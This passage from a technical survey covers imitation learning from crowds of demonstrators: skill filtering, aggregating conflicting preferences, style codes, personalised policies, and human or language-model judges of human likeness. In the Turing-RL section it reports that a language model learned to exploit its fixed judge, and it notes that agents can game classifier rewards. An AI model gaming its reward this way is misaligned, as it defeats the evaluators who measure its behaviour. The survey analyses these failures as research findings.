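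Part of LEOS-IL's lead may reflect how badly the other methods trained. The good program scored 6,766 on Ant and the poor one 1,266, so a policy that matched the wide test's pool would have scored about 4,000. GAIL reached only 1,387. The choice of checkpoint also matters, and the table averages the last five saved versions of each policy. On Swimmer in the wide test, behaviour cloning averaged 21, but its best version scored 329, more than LEOS-IL's 305, though engineers would have trouble finding that version without the true reward.

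The first stage worked almost perfectly in the wide test, where more than 99.8% of the recordings it labelled good were good. This share, called precision, fell in the narrow test to 52% on Ant, 74% on HalfCheetah, 79% on Swimmer and 43% on Walker2d. On Ant, the first stage found nearly all of the 3,000 good recordings but also labelled about 2,900 of the 27,000 poor ones good. The second stage raised precision to between 88% and 99.9%.

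To get this recovery, Pan and colleagues set k, the fraction of recordings to treat as good, to the true share of good recordings, which engineers might not know. On Ant in the narrow test, the score was 5,932 with the correct k of 0.1, 3,663 with 0.15 and 1,757 with 0.2. The first stage's estimates of expertise averaged about 0.2, so using them to set k would probably have lowered the score sharply. Setting k too low is safer than setting it too high, since 0.05 still gave 5,888.

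In the narrow test, the first stage was also sensitive to α′, the assumed share of good recordings. With α′ at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it labelled every Ant recording poor. At 0.6, its accuracy fell from 90% to 20%.

### Crowds whose mistakes differ in kind

For each task, Pan and colleagues created all six demonstrators from one program. They trained it, saved an early version as the poor policy and the final version as the good one, and mixed recordings of the two in six proportions. The data therefore followed LEOS-IL's model exactly. The two versions also seem to have behaved very differently, which would explain the near-perfect precision in the wide test.

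Real operators make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each drive well 70% of the time. The rest of the time, Ana rolls into the cycle lane, Ben hesitates at the kerb and Chloe cuts too close to the fountain. They are equally skilled, but the classifier can identify each of them by their mistakes. LEOS-IL's formula allows for only one kind of poor behaviour. If each person contributes the same amount of data, the values that best predict who acted give a score of 1 to one person's mistakes, 0 to the other two people's mistakes and 0.5 to everything that all three do well.

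If Ana is the one who stands out and an expert confirms that hesitating is a mistake, rolling into the cycle lane still has a score of 1. The robot would then prefer Ana's mistake to the behaviour that all three operators get right. Harmless habits can cause a similar problem. If only the most skilled operator passes the fountain on the left, going left will look like a sign of skill.

With three or more operators, engineers can check for this before training a robot. Under LEOS-IL's model, a single number, r, determines all the operators' probabilities for a given action. Engineers could train an ordinary classifier without the formula and see whether its predictions follow that pattern. In the example, the predictions wouldn't follow it, because the classifier would attribute each kind of mistake to a different operator with near certainty.

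Demonstrators whose gaps differ may also know different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, simulated this case in a grid with 20 shortcuts. Each of up to 20 demonstrators knew one shortcut and walked past the others. A standard method that fits one reward function to the pooled data by likelihood hardly improved as demonstrators joined. Under the reward function it learned, the truly best policy fell short of the maximum by 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20. At each shortcut, the demonstrators who walked past outnumbered the one who knew it. The method assigned everyone the same noise level, so the result doesn't directly test methods such as ILEED that estimate skill.

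Kim and colleagues instead ask the engineers to declare a limit, ε_k, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They keep only the reward functions r that satisfy every limit:

(best total reward possible under r) − (demonstrator k's total reward under r) ≤ ε_k.

Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions. For example, a reward function under which shortcut 7 wastes time may put the one person who uses that shortcut over their limit. Many reward functions usually remain, including useless ones that reward everything equally, so Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. This reduced the shortfall from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, although no demonstrator knew more than one shortcut.

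The limits replace the assumption that everyone's mistakes have the same form, but the engineers must choose the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose rules out very little. At the cycle lane, if the engineers declared that the 70 operators who roll out are nearly perfect, they would build those operators' mistake into the reward.

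## When people want different things

Estimating skill makes sense only if everyone is attempting the same task with the same goals. Suppose instead that all the operators are skilled but disagree about which of three routes the robot should take across the square. Route A is fast, route B keeps the robot away from the café tables, and route C is fairly fast and fairly quiet. Half of the operators value A at 10 and B at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone values C at 7.

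Each operator drives their favourite route, so the recordings contain routes A and B equally often and never C. Behaviour cloning and GAIL both reproduce that split, which is worth an average of 5 to each half of the crowd. Always taking C would be worth 7 to everyone. Weighting the operators by skill wouldn't help, because nobody made a mistake.

More data won't always help either. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies experts whose policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. It constructs a task where a policy cloned from the experts' pooled data does worse than some other policy on every aim, even with infinite data. The shortfall is at least a third of the highest possible total reward.

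The recordings also don't show that C is worth 7. They would be the same if everyone valued C at 1, and then the robot would be right to avoid it. To find a good compromise, the engineers need either an assumption about how people's aims are related or more information about what people want.

### Teachers who nearly agree

One such assumption is that people's aims are noisy versions of a single shared aim. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, describe each action by d features, such as speed and quietness. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and person i has the weights

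w_i = w* + η_i,

where w* is the shared set of weights and η_i is random noise. Each person acts optimally for their own weights, and the learner tries to do well under w*.

Their approach uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They consider algorithms that match feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. Because the reward is linear in the features, any policy that matches the crowd's feature expectations earns the same reward as the crowd under w*, even though w* is unknown.

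Matching the crowd to within a small error can take many people. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and total rewards of at most 20, the theorem requires about 106,000 people, with 39 recorded steps each, to come within 1 point of the crowd's average reward with 95% confidence. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number may be large and mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people.

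The crowd's average reward can still be well below the best possible. Noothigattu and colleagues bound the gap. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of features and doesn't shrink as more people join. In the square, A might score 10 for speed and 0 for quietness, B the reverse, and C 7 for both. The crowd's average is 5 for each feature, so a policy that always took C would fail to match it because C scores higher on both.

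They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can beat the crowd's average, although they write that they "spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite". In their construction, a third of the people choose each of three actions, although one action is best under w*. A different w*, with a different best action, would produce the same choices, so even someone who knew every person's policy couldn't tell which action was best.

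Outside the worst case, a method can sometimes find the best option even when few people choose it. For tasks with a single decision and normally distributed noise, the paper's method looks for the weights w* that best predict how many people choose each option. In one test, a balanced option was worth 2 under the shared weights, and two lopsided options were worth 2 − δ each. At δ = 0.5, with the noise used in the test, only about 22% of people would choose the balanced option. With 500 simulated people, the method found the balanced option in every run well before δ was large enough to make that option the most popular. The method failed when δ was close to zero and hardly anyone chose the balanced option.

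This works because the engineers know the features and the shape of the noise. If many people choose one extreme and about as many choose the opposite one, the model's estimate of the shared weights falls between them. The same reasoning would favour C for the square. But the two halves of that crowd don't share one set of preferences obscured by noise, so the answer would depend on how strongly we assume each half feels.

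### Why adding up rewards is difficult

Adding everyone's rewards and choosing the policy with the highest total can make the choice depend on the scale of people's rewards, even when that scale doesn't affect how they drive. For one person from each half, A and B each total 10 and C totals 14, so the policy chosen is C. If we triple the rewards of the people who like A, they still prefer A to C and C to B, and would drive as before. But A now totals 30 and C totals 28, so under this rule the robot should always take A.

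Engineers can't tell from people's behaviour which scale is right, so they have to choose one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), for example, averages the stakeholders' weights after rescaling each person's set of weights to the same length. This treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall, which is a decision about fairness rather than a measurement.

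Apart from the scale, demonstrations leave much of a reward function undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that experts vary their actions somewhat, choosing better ones more often. Then any function v of the state gives a reward function that explains one expert's policy perfectly:

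r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where λ measures how much the expert varies and s′ is the next state. The engineers therefore have one unknown number for every state.

Observing a second expert with the same reward function may let the engineers determine those numbers, but only if that expert acts in a different environment or has a different discount factor. In Rolland and colleagues' exact test, the engineers build a matrix from the two experts' discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states. They can recover the reward, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

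A hundred equally patient operators driving in the same square provide the same equations as one operator, so they identify no more of the reward. When each person has their own reward function, each may have to drive in more than one square for it to be identified. Some parts of the reward can't be identified from any data. For example, if the state includes the weather, no number of experts can show how much they enjoy sunshine, although that doesn't matter for a robot that can't change the weather.

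### Voting on policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem of scale by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. There are infinitely many policies, including mixtures such as taking A on 30% of days, so the paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure instead of listing them all. The occupancy measures together form a many-sided solid. A policy's percentile for one person is the share of the solid's volume that represents policies the person likes no better than that one.

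For the three routes, the percentiles are:

| Policy | Value to each half of the crowd | Percentile for each half |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 5 and 5 | 36 and 36 |
| Always A | 10 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Always C | 7 and 7 | 70 and 70 |

The max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest percentile is highest. Here, that policy is to always take C. Tripling one group's rewards doesn't change the choice, because the group still ranks its preferences in the same order.

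Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are and however much they disagree, some policy reaches at least the 1/e quantile, about the 37th percentile, for everyone. No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose each of n people dislikes a different action and cares about nothing else, and there are no other actions. Any policy must then take someone's disliked action at least 1/n of the time, and when n is large this puts that person no higher than about the 37th percentile.

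They also show that a policy exists in the proportional veto core. Roughly, no group of 60% of the people unanimously prefers 40% of the policies to the chosen one, and likewise for groups of other sizes. An algorithm that can estimate volumes can efficiently find policies with either property.

Familiar voting rules are harder to compute. Under plurality, each person votes only for policies that are perfect for them. Finding the winner, or even a policy with reasonably close to the winning number of votes, is intractable in general unless P = NP. Finding the policy that the most people place above a given percentile is also intractable if that percentile is higher than 87.5. In practice, however, standard optimisation software solved problems with 243 states and ten people in under ten minutes.

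Those problems involved choosing which of five warehouses to inspect. In one version, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 when they maximised total reward, 0.29 when they put the worst-off person first and 0.02 under the max-quantile rule. However, they had scaled each person's rewards randomly, which handicaps any method that compares raw rewards.

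Percentiles have their own weakness, because they depend on which other policies exist. Adding a fourth route that everyone values at 0 would raise C from the 70th percentile to the 91st, even though nobody's opinion of C changed. Every voting rule has some flaw like this. Arrow's theorem proves that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the theorem to reward functions fitted to several annotators' comparisons, and recommends that engineers state which condition their method gives up.

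Many engineers who fit a reward function to comparisons are using a voting rule without realising it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard fitting method ranks the options by Borda count, which gives an option a point for every rival that a voter places below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward function.

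In the square, half the crowd ranks the routes A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every comparison splits 50/50, so all three routes get the same Borda count and the same learned reward. The comparisons don't show that C is nearly as good as everyone's favourite. The engineers could find out by asking people to choose between always taking C and tossing a coin between A and B. Everyone would choose C, which is worth 7, over the coin toss, which is worth 5 on average. If C were worth only 4, everyone would choose the coin toss.

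### Copying the range of styles

A compromise is useless for predicting what people will do. Game developers, for example, want artificial players that try a new level in as many ways as real players would. As the fountain and statue example showed, ordinary GAIL may mix several people's styles within one crossing. A latent code can prevent this by giving the policy one style to follow from start to finish.

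Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw a code c at the start of each rollout and keep it fixed. The policy becomes π(a|s,c). Since GAIL could simply ignore the code, they also train a network Q to guess the code from the agent's behaviour, and reward the policy when the guesses are right:

min_{π,Q} max_D E_human[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] − λ₁ E_π[log Q(c|s,a)] − λ₂ H(π).

The term with Q pushes different codes towards visibly different behaviour without anyone having to label the styles, and the discriminator keeps all of that behaviour close to what people do.

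They tested this with 80 recordings of people overtaking a car in a driving simulator, on either the left or the right. Given two codes, the agent learned to pass on the left for one and on the right for the other. Applied to the human recordings, Q identified the correct side for 81.9% of state–action pairs, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method. Ordinary GAIL passed on the right and then swerved left, which matched many of the recorded state–action pairs but no whole manoeuvre.

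The engineers have to choose the number of codes and how often to draw each one in advance. Suppose they draw two codes equally often, but 70% of drivers pass on the left. The agent can match the crowd only if it sometimes passes on each side with at least one of the codes. For example, it could pass on the left every time with one code and 40% of the time with the other.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, use a random code without fixing the number of styles. Their method, AILAD, also needs much less detailed data. Its discriminator never receives a state or an action, only a summary of each finished game, such as the number of shots fired. If m is the list of summary metrics, the discriminator is

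D(m) = e^{f(m)} / (e^{f(m)} + p_agent(m)),

where f is a neural network and p_agent is an estimate of how often the agent produces those metrics. At the end of a game, the agent receives the same reward as in AIRL, log D − log(1 − D), so it earns more for styles it has neglected.

The code is a list of random numbers drawn before each game. Without it, the agent's games would differ only because of chance in its moves and in the game itself. AILAD has no equivalent of Q, so nothing forces the agent to use the code.

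The researchers tested AILAD on a turn-based strategy game in which three heroes fight a group of enemies. Twenty-five people supplied 200 games for training and 25 more games on a new level. The seven metrics covered attacks made, attacks suffered and the use of special abilities. The table shows the average difference between the agents' metrics and the players' across all seven; lower is better. CARMI is an earlier method that gives the agent target values for the metrics and penalises it for missing them.

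| Method | Training levels | New level |
|---|---|---|
| AILAD | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| No random code | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| No pre-training of the discriminator | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Discriminator updated as often as the agent | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary discriminator, without p_agent | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Stricter pre-training | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Discriminator frozen after pre-training | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CARMI | 0.33 | 0.59 |

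The code helped, but less than keeping the discriminator up to date. All versions did much worse on the new level. The distances compare one metric at a time, so they don't show whether the agent combined the metrics as individual players did.

An agent can also match a summary of people's play and still play worse than they do. On the training levels, the agent made and suffered about as many attacks as people did, but it won 66% of its games, while they won 89%. Its heroes lost 55% of their health, compared with 31% for the players' heroes. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest adding more metrics about defence, and acknowledge that they can guarantee little about behaviour the metrics don't cover. A delivery robot trained to match the number of times people brake could do so by braking on an empty path and failing to brake for a cyclist.

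Neither method distinguishes differences in taste from errors. InfoGAIL could assign one code to waiting at the cycle lane and another to rolling out, as if both were equally acceptable.

### Letting each user choose

When people want different things, the robot could learn a separate policy for each of them. The simplest way is to train each policy only on that operator's recordings, but one person may not supply enough data. MA-BC, a method by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, lets operators share data where they agree. It finds every state in which two operators acted differently, then trains each operator's policy on all of that person's data plus everyone else's data from the other states. If operators disagree in only 20 of 1,000 states, each person's own recordings mainly have to cover those 20.

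This saves data only if the operators tend to visit the same states. In three small simulated tasks, MA-BC approached the best achievable trade-offs with less data than separate cloning needed, while cloning the pooled data never reached them. The basic version requires knowing who made each recording. It also learns only policies that someone demonstrated, so in the square it would find A and B but not C.

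Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, instead start from comparisons between recorded trajectories, and aim to serve people who weren't in the original crowd. Their method, P3L, works as follows:

1. Train a network to summarise each trajectory τ as a list of numbers, φ(τ).
2. For each comparison, subtract the summary of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one.
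3. Use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these differences to a few directions. Keep both ends of each direction, since one user may like what another dislikes.
4. Ask a new user to compare some pairs, and give more weight to the directions that predict the answers.
5. Train a policy for that user on the resulting reward function.

When two people answer the same question in opposite ways, an ordinary reward function averages out their disagreement. PCA preserves it because their answers produce differences that point in opposite directions along the same line.

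However, the anonymous version therefore learns little from the crowd's answers. It doesn't use them to train its summaries, and reversing an answer only changes the sign of a difference. Signs affect PCA only through the average difference it subtracts, which is close to zero if the crowd is evenly split. Shuffling an evenly split crowd's answers would therefore give almost the same directions, so most of the personalisation must come from the new user's own answers. In the version that records who gave each answer, the answers also shape the summaries.

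The experiments used simulated users who each cared about a single objective. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm had to do whichever job the user wanted, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The baseline fits a single reward function to everyone:

| Task and measure | One reward for all | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, comparisons predicted | 55% | 94% | 93% |
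| Reaching, reward earned | 16.7 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Kitchen with two jobs, comparisons predicted | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Kitchen with two jobs, success rate | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| Kitchen with four jobs, comparisons predicted | 55% | 72% | 78% |
| Kitchen with four jobs, success rate | 0% | 5% | 66% |

The anonymous version predicted users' choices well in the kitchen but rarely produced a robot that could do the job. A reward function can rank recorded trajectories correctly and still work poorly for training. Knowing who gave each answer improved the robot's behaviour much more than it improved the predictions.

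P3L worked well for users whose objective was missing from the crowd's data. After 30 answers from such a user on the reaching task, the anonymous version predicted 94% of the user's further choices. But P3L has to train a new policy for every user, and engineers have to choose the number of directions in advance.

Other systems train one policy that takes the desired style as an input. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes a game agent that fights machines in whatever style a user requests. When asked to remove parts from the machines, it removed about twice as many as in other styles. Some styles reduced its chance of winning, so users had to decide how much performance to give up. *UBCL* (2025) trains an agent in a range of styles without human demonstrations. Engineers can then use a particular player's data to set the agent's inputs, without further training.

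### Compromise, spread or choice

In the square, the three options have different values and need different data:

| Option | Average value to each half of the crowd | What the engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| One compromise policy | 7 and 7 | People's preferences over routes that nobody drove, and a rule for combining them |
| A faithful spread | 5 and 5 | Recordings or summaries of many people's behaviour, without names |
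| A policy that each user can steer | 10 and 10 | Varied behaviour to learn from, and some answers or a chosen style from each user |

The faithful spread has the lowest value, but it is the right choice for artificial operators in a simulator because those operators should take A and B as often as people do. It is also the only option that needs no information about what people want.

Steering is most valuable when each customer's choice affects only that customer. In a public square, the choice also affects other people. A customer in a hurry could set the robot to roll straight into the cycle lane, and a cyclist who had to brake would have no say. Engineers could let customers choose only among policies that are acceptable to cyclists and pedestrians. Setting those limits would require a compromise between the groups, and recordings of the operators' driving wouldn't show what the cyclists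 wanted.

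## People and language models as judges of human likeness

Someone who has never steered the robot can watch it move and judge whether a person was steering, and a language model can judge whether a person wrote a text. Engineers can use these judgments in place of a trained discriminator, or to check a policy trained with one. A discriminator learns from recordings how often people do something compared with the agent, whereas a judge relies on a general idea of how people behave. A policy trained on a judge's verdicts therefore learns to match that idea, whether or not it is accurate.

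### HumanGAN: training on what listeners accept

Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *HumanGAN*, replaced the discriminator with crowdworkers. They started from the generative adversarial network (GAN), the method that GAIL adapts to behaviour, in which a generator turns random numbers into artificial data and learns to fool a discriminator. Their generator produces vowel sounds x_1, x_2 and so on, and training aims to maximise

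Σ_n D(x_n),

where D(x) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which listeners accept x as a natural voice. The formula doesn't contain any real recordings.

A generator normally improves by following the gradient of D, the direction of change that raises D fastest. A program can calculate this for a neural network but not for a listener, so Fujii and colleagues estimate it by natural evolution strategies, a method that tries small random changes:

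1. Generate a sound x.
2. Draw a random change Δ from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and synthesise x + Δ and x − Δ.
3. Ask a listener which version sounds more natural. The answer becomes a number d from −1 to 1, where 1 means that x + Δ sounds much more natural.
4. Repeat with R different changes and pool the answers: gradient ≈ Σ_r d_r Δ_r / (2σ²R).
5. Adjust the generator so that its sounds move in that direction.

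Judges could compare a slightly faster crossing by the robot with a slightly slower one. If they prefer the faster version each time, d and Δ always have the same sign, so every product is positive and training raises the speed. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. The size of σ matters because listeners can't hear a very small change, and a very large one gives an inaccurate gradient.

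The experiment used the Japanese vowel "a" and described each voice by two numbers, calculated from recordings of 199 women. Training took four rounds, with 100 sounds per round and five changes per sound. Adjusting a generator with only two outputs therefore took 2,000 comparisons, and a driving policy would need far more.

In a separate test, 96 listeners rated sounds from across the two-number space and accepted a wider range as natural than the 199 speakers had produced. An ordinary GAN learns to stay within the recorded range, while HumanGAN can also produce other sounds that listeners accept. Ratings of HumanGAN's sounds rose during training. Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021), in *HumanACGAN*, extended the method to two vowels by also asking listeners how well each sound matched the intended vowel. Listeners again accepted a wider range than the recorded one.

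Fujii and colleagues' objective doesn't require the generator to cover the whole range of sounds that listeners accept, although they describe it as learning that whole distribution. The objective is a sum that is highest when every sound is the one listeners like best. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can collapse to that sound if its first sounds are already close to it. They avoided this by starting with a generator that already covered much of the accepted range, and they stopped training after four rounds. Within the range listeners accept, the variety of the generator's sounds therefore depends on where training starts and stops.

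The same thing would happen at the cycle lane, where 70% of operators roll out and 30% wait. Suppose judges accept rolling out as human 80% of the time and waiting 90% of the time. A policy trained on these verdicts learns to wait every time. A trained discriminator would lower the reward for waiting once the robot waited more often than people do. The judges' verdicts don't change, because each crossing still looks human and the judges don't track how often the robot waits.

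### The Navigation Turing Test

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, tested whether a classifier could replace them. Seven people and two reinforcement learning agents steered a character through a large video-game map to one of 16 destinations. Both agents received their position and the direction of the goal, and one, the hybrid agent, also received a coarse depth image.

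Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of videos and picked the more human-like one in each. In six of these pairs, half the judges compared a person with the hybrid agent and picked the person 84% of the time. The other half compared a person with the simpler agent and picked the person 77% of the time. The majority was right on every one of these pairs, which is likely when individual judges are right this often.

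In the remaining four pairs, both groups compared the two agents with each other. The first group picked the hybrid agent 78% of the time and the second group 62%, although both watched the same kind of video. Devlin and colleagues suspect that the judges' standards depended on what else they had seen. The results are also hard to reconcile with a single scale of human likeness, because judges picked the hybrid agent over the simpler one but found it slightly easier to tell from a person.

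The researchers then trained six classifiers. They assumed that human verdicts would be too scarce for training, so they labeled each video only by whether a person or an agent had produced it, as in adversarial imitation learning. On new players and new versions of the agents, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 85.0%. The two best classifiers received only the character's position over time, although the judges had watched video. One had the same design as a typical GAIL discriminator.

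None of the classifiers could reliably predict which of the two agents people would find more human-like. Their rankings of these pairs correlated little with the judges' rankings, and some were reversed. This is a serious weakness for training, because a policy improves by comparing its own attempts, all of which come from an agent. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the classifiers as a reward, since an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

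### What the judges look for

Two years later, several of the same researchers built an agent that passed. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, watched the earlier agents and noted three visible flaws: they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The researchers added a penalty for each flaw to the hybrid agent's reward and gave it finer control over turning. Crowdworkers then compared each agent with human players, in six pairs of videos per judge:

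| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler agent | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid agent | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid agent with penalties | 92 | 50% |

Each judge compared only six pairs, so the median is coarse and could hide a small remaining difference. But the change is large, and the new agent learned nothing from human recordings. It passed because the researchers had removed the flaws that people notice. A high score from human judges is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to behave like people.

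The judges also explained their choices, most often mentioning smooth movement, attention to the surroundings and a clear sense of direction, but they disagreed about what these cues meant. Judges who were usually right tended to describe smooth movement as human. Less accurate judges more often gave it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Pooling the two groups' answers would partly cancel out a useful cue.

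Engineers can't easily identify the better judges by asking how experienced or certain they are. Experience with video games didn't predict accuracy, and judges were about as certain about the new agent, which they couldn't tell from a person, as about the simpler one.

The survey asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world, but some judges answered a different question. One judge objected that such a long jump would hurt a real person, while another thought bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. The robot's judges could disagree in the same way, because a remote operator steers differently from how a pedestrian walks.

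### Tests of simulated robot hands

Recent tests have moved on to dexterous control. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hand to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen and move a ball. Their method, MAQ, compresses human demonstrations into a small set of short movements, and a reinforcement learning agent chooses among them to complete the task. HiMAQ, which Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, adds a second, finer set of movements.

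In both studies, judges saw a person's attempt beside an agent's and chose the human one. The table shows how often they chose the agent by mistake:

| | Guo and colleagues | Luqman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 | 22 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 24% |
| Best agent without human movements | 24% | 25% |
| Best MAQ agent | 39% | 37% |
| Best HiMAQ agent | – | 43% |

The human movements probably helped, but the order of the best agents is uncertain. Luqman and colleagues' judges made 528 choices about ten agents, or roughly 53 per agent. The sampling error for each agent is about 13 percentage points either way, so a lead of 43% over 37% could easily be due to chance. The videos were also not typical of the agents, because the researchers ranked each agent's 25 attempts at a task by success and human likeness and drew the videos from the top five.

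Both studies also asked judges to compare agents with each other. The results of these comparisons depend on which agents are in the test, so the direct comparison with a person is more informative. In the first study, the best MAQ agent scored close to people, winning 71% of its comparisons to their 74%, but many of its opponents were weak. When Luqman and colleagues included only people, MAQ agents and HiMAQ agents, people won 71%, the best HiMAQ agent 54% and the best MAQ agent 48%.

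Behaviour cloning did badly although it was trained only to copy people. It completed 11% of its attempts on average, and judges used failure as one of the signs of a machine. They sometimes treated people's errors the same way. One judge rejected a human demonstration in which the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. An agent that learned from such verdicts would stop overshooting, even though the person it was supposed to imitate overshot.

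### Turing-RL: a language model as the judge

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts directly as the reward. Their method, Turing-RL, trains a language model to write the next message a particular person would send in a conversation with a chatbot or a discussion on Reddit. Such a model could serve as an artificial user for testing other systems.

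The model first learns by supervised training on real messages. Then, for each new context, reinforcement learning takes over:

1. The model writes four candidate replies.
2. A much larger language model, the judge, receives each candidate beside the real reply, in random order, along with examples of the person's earlier messages.
3. The judge gives a score s from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real reply is clearly the human one, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means that the candidate looks like the human one.
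4. The candidate earns a reward of (min(s, 5) − 1)/6, less a penalty if its length is too far from the real reply's.
5. Training makes the candidates that beat the average of the four more likely.

Unlike a discriminator trained on human text, this judge stays the same throughout.

Wang and colleagues added the cap of 5 because the model had learned to exploit the judge in early experiments. They reasoned that a reply that looks much more human than a real person's is a warning sign, so scores of 6 and 7 count as 5.

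The cap limits the problem but doesn't remove it. A perfect imitator would average a score of 4, because its replies and the real ones would be interchangeable. If half its replies score 2 and half score 6, its average reward is (0.17 + 0.67)/2 = 0.42, while a model that always scores 5 earns 0.67. Training therefore still favours replies that look slightly more human than the real ones, and reliably convincing replies over a natural mixture of convincing and odd ones.

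### Why a perfect imitator scores 50%

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to test the results. Each recruit read ten users' past messages and, for every user, chose which of two replies was real. The study covered three models and two kinds of conversation. Each of the six combinations had 100 users and six votes per user, or 600 votes. The table shows how often people picked the model's reply over the real one, with 95% intervals:

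| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 49% ± 6.1 | 41% ± 4.5 |
| Reward for matching the real reply's content | 50% ± 5.5 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5.0 | 50% ± 5.1 |

On chat, Turing-RL did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, it did better than supervised training alone, but there was no clear difference between the two rewards.

The ideal score for an imitator is 50%, because even a perfect judge can only guess when the model's replies come from the same distribution as the person's. A model that scores 57% gives replies that differ from real ones in a way that appeals to the judges, so it isn't a better imitator than one that scores 50%.

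A model can beat 50% by leaving out people's unusual behaviour. Suppose users send a typical reply 70% of the time and an odd one 30% of the time, and judges always prefer the typical one. A model that sends only typical replies then ties in 70% of pairs, which split evenly, and wins the other 30%. Judges pick it 35% + 30% = 65% of the time, even though it never sends the odd replies. In one of the paper's chat examples, the real user changed the subject while every model stuck to it. Differences like this could explain the 57%, but one example isn't enough to show that they do.

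A score of 50% doesn't prove that the imitation is perfect, because judges who guess at random would also give every model 50%. On Reddit, the model from supervised training scored 41%, which shows that the judges could detect at least some differences. But they took longer over Reddit replies. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as support for broad trends rather than as conclusive.

### Why 600 votes count for fewer

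With 600 independent votes and a result of 57%, the 95% sampling error would be

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/600) = 0.040,

or four percentage points either way. The reported interval is wider, at five points, because the votes aren't independent. Six people judged each pair, and if the real reply contained an obvious clue, most of them probably noticed it. Their votes say a lot about that pair but little about the next one.

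Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a win rate for each of the 100 users and based the interval on how much those rates varied. About 380 independent votes would give the same five-point interval. A rerun with 60 votes for each of the same 100 users would measure those users' results more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about other users. Adding users would reduce both kinds of uncertainty.

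Even five points may be slightly too narrow, because the interval is calculated as if the 100 win rates were independent. Each recruit judged ten users, so one recruit's mistaken idea about how people write could affect ten of those rates.

### Are people or models the better judges?

Wang and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with that of a second language model, which was not used in training. For 50 users in each setting, they took the majority of about six human votes and the majority of the model judge's verdicts. The model judge was generally more accurate than the human majority, except on Turing-RL's chat replies, where the two were similar. Turing-RL's replies were the hardest for both to tell from real ones.

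The comparison somewhat favours the model judge because Wang and colleagues left out every case in which it gave a score of 4, while people had to choose even when they had no idea. Spotting the real reply accurately is also not enough to make a judge a good source of reward. The Navigation Turing Test showed that a judge can separate people from agents well and still rank two agents badly.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a 2026 study in which AI agents judged and imitated one another, found that the judges used stylistic cues and asked science and logic questions more often than people do in such tests. A policy trained to satisfy human judges might therefore not satisfy language models, and vice versa.

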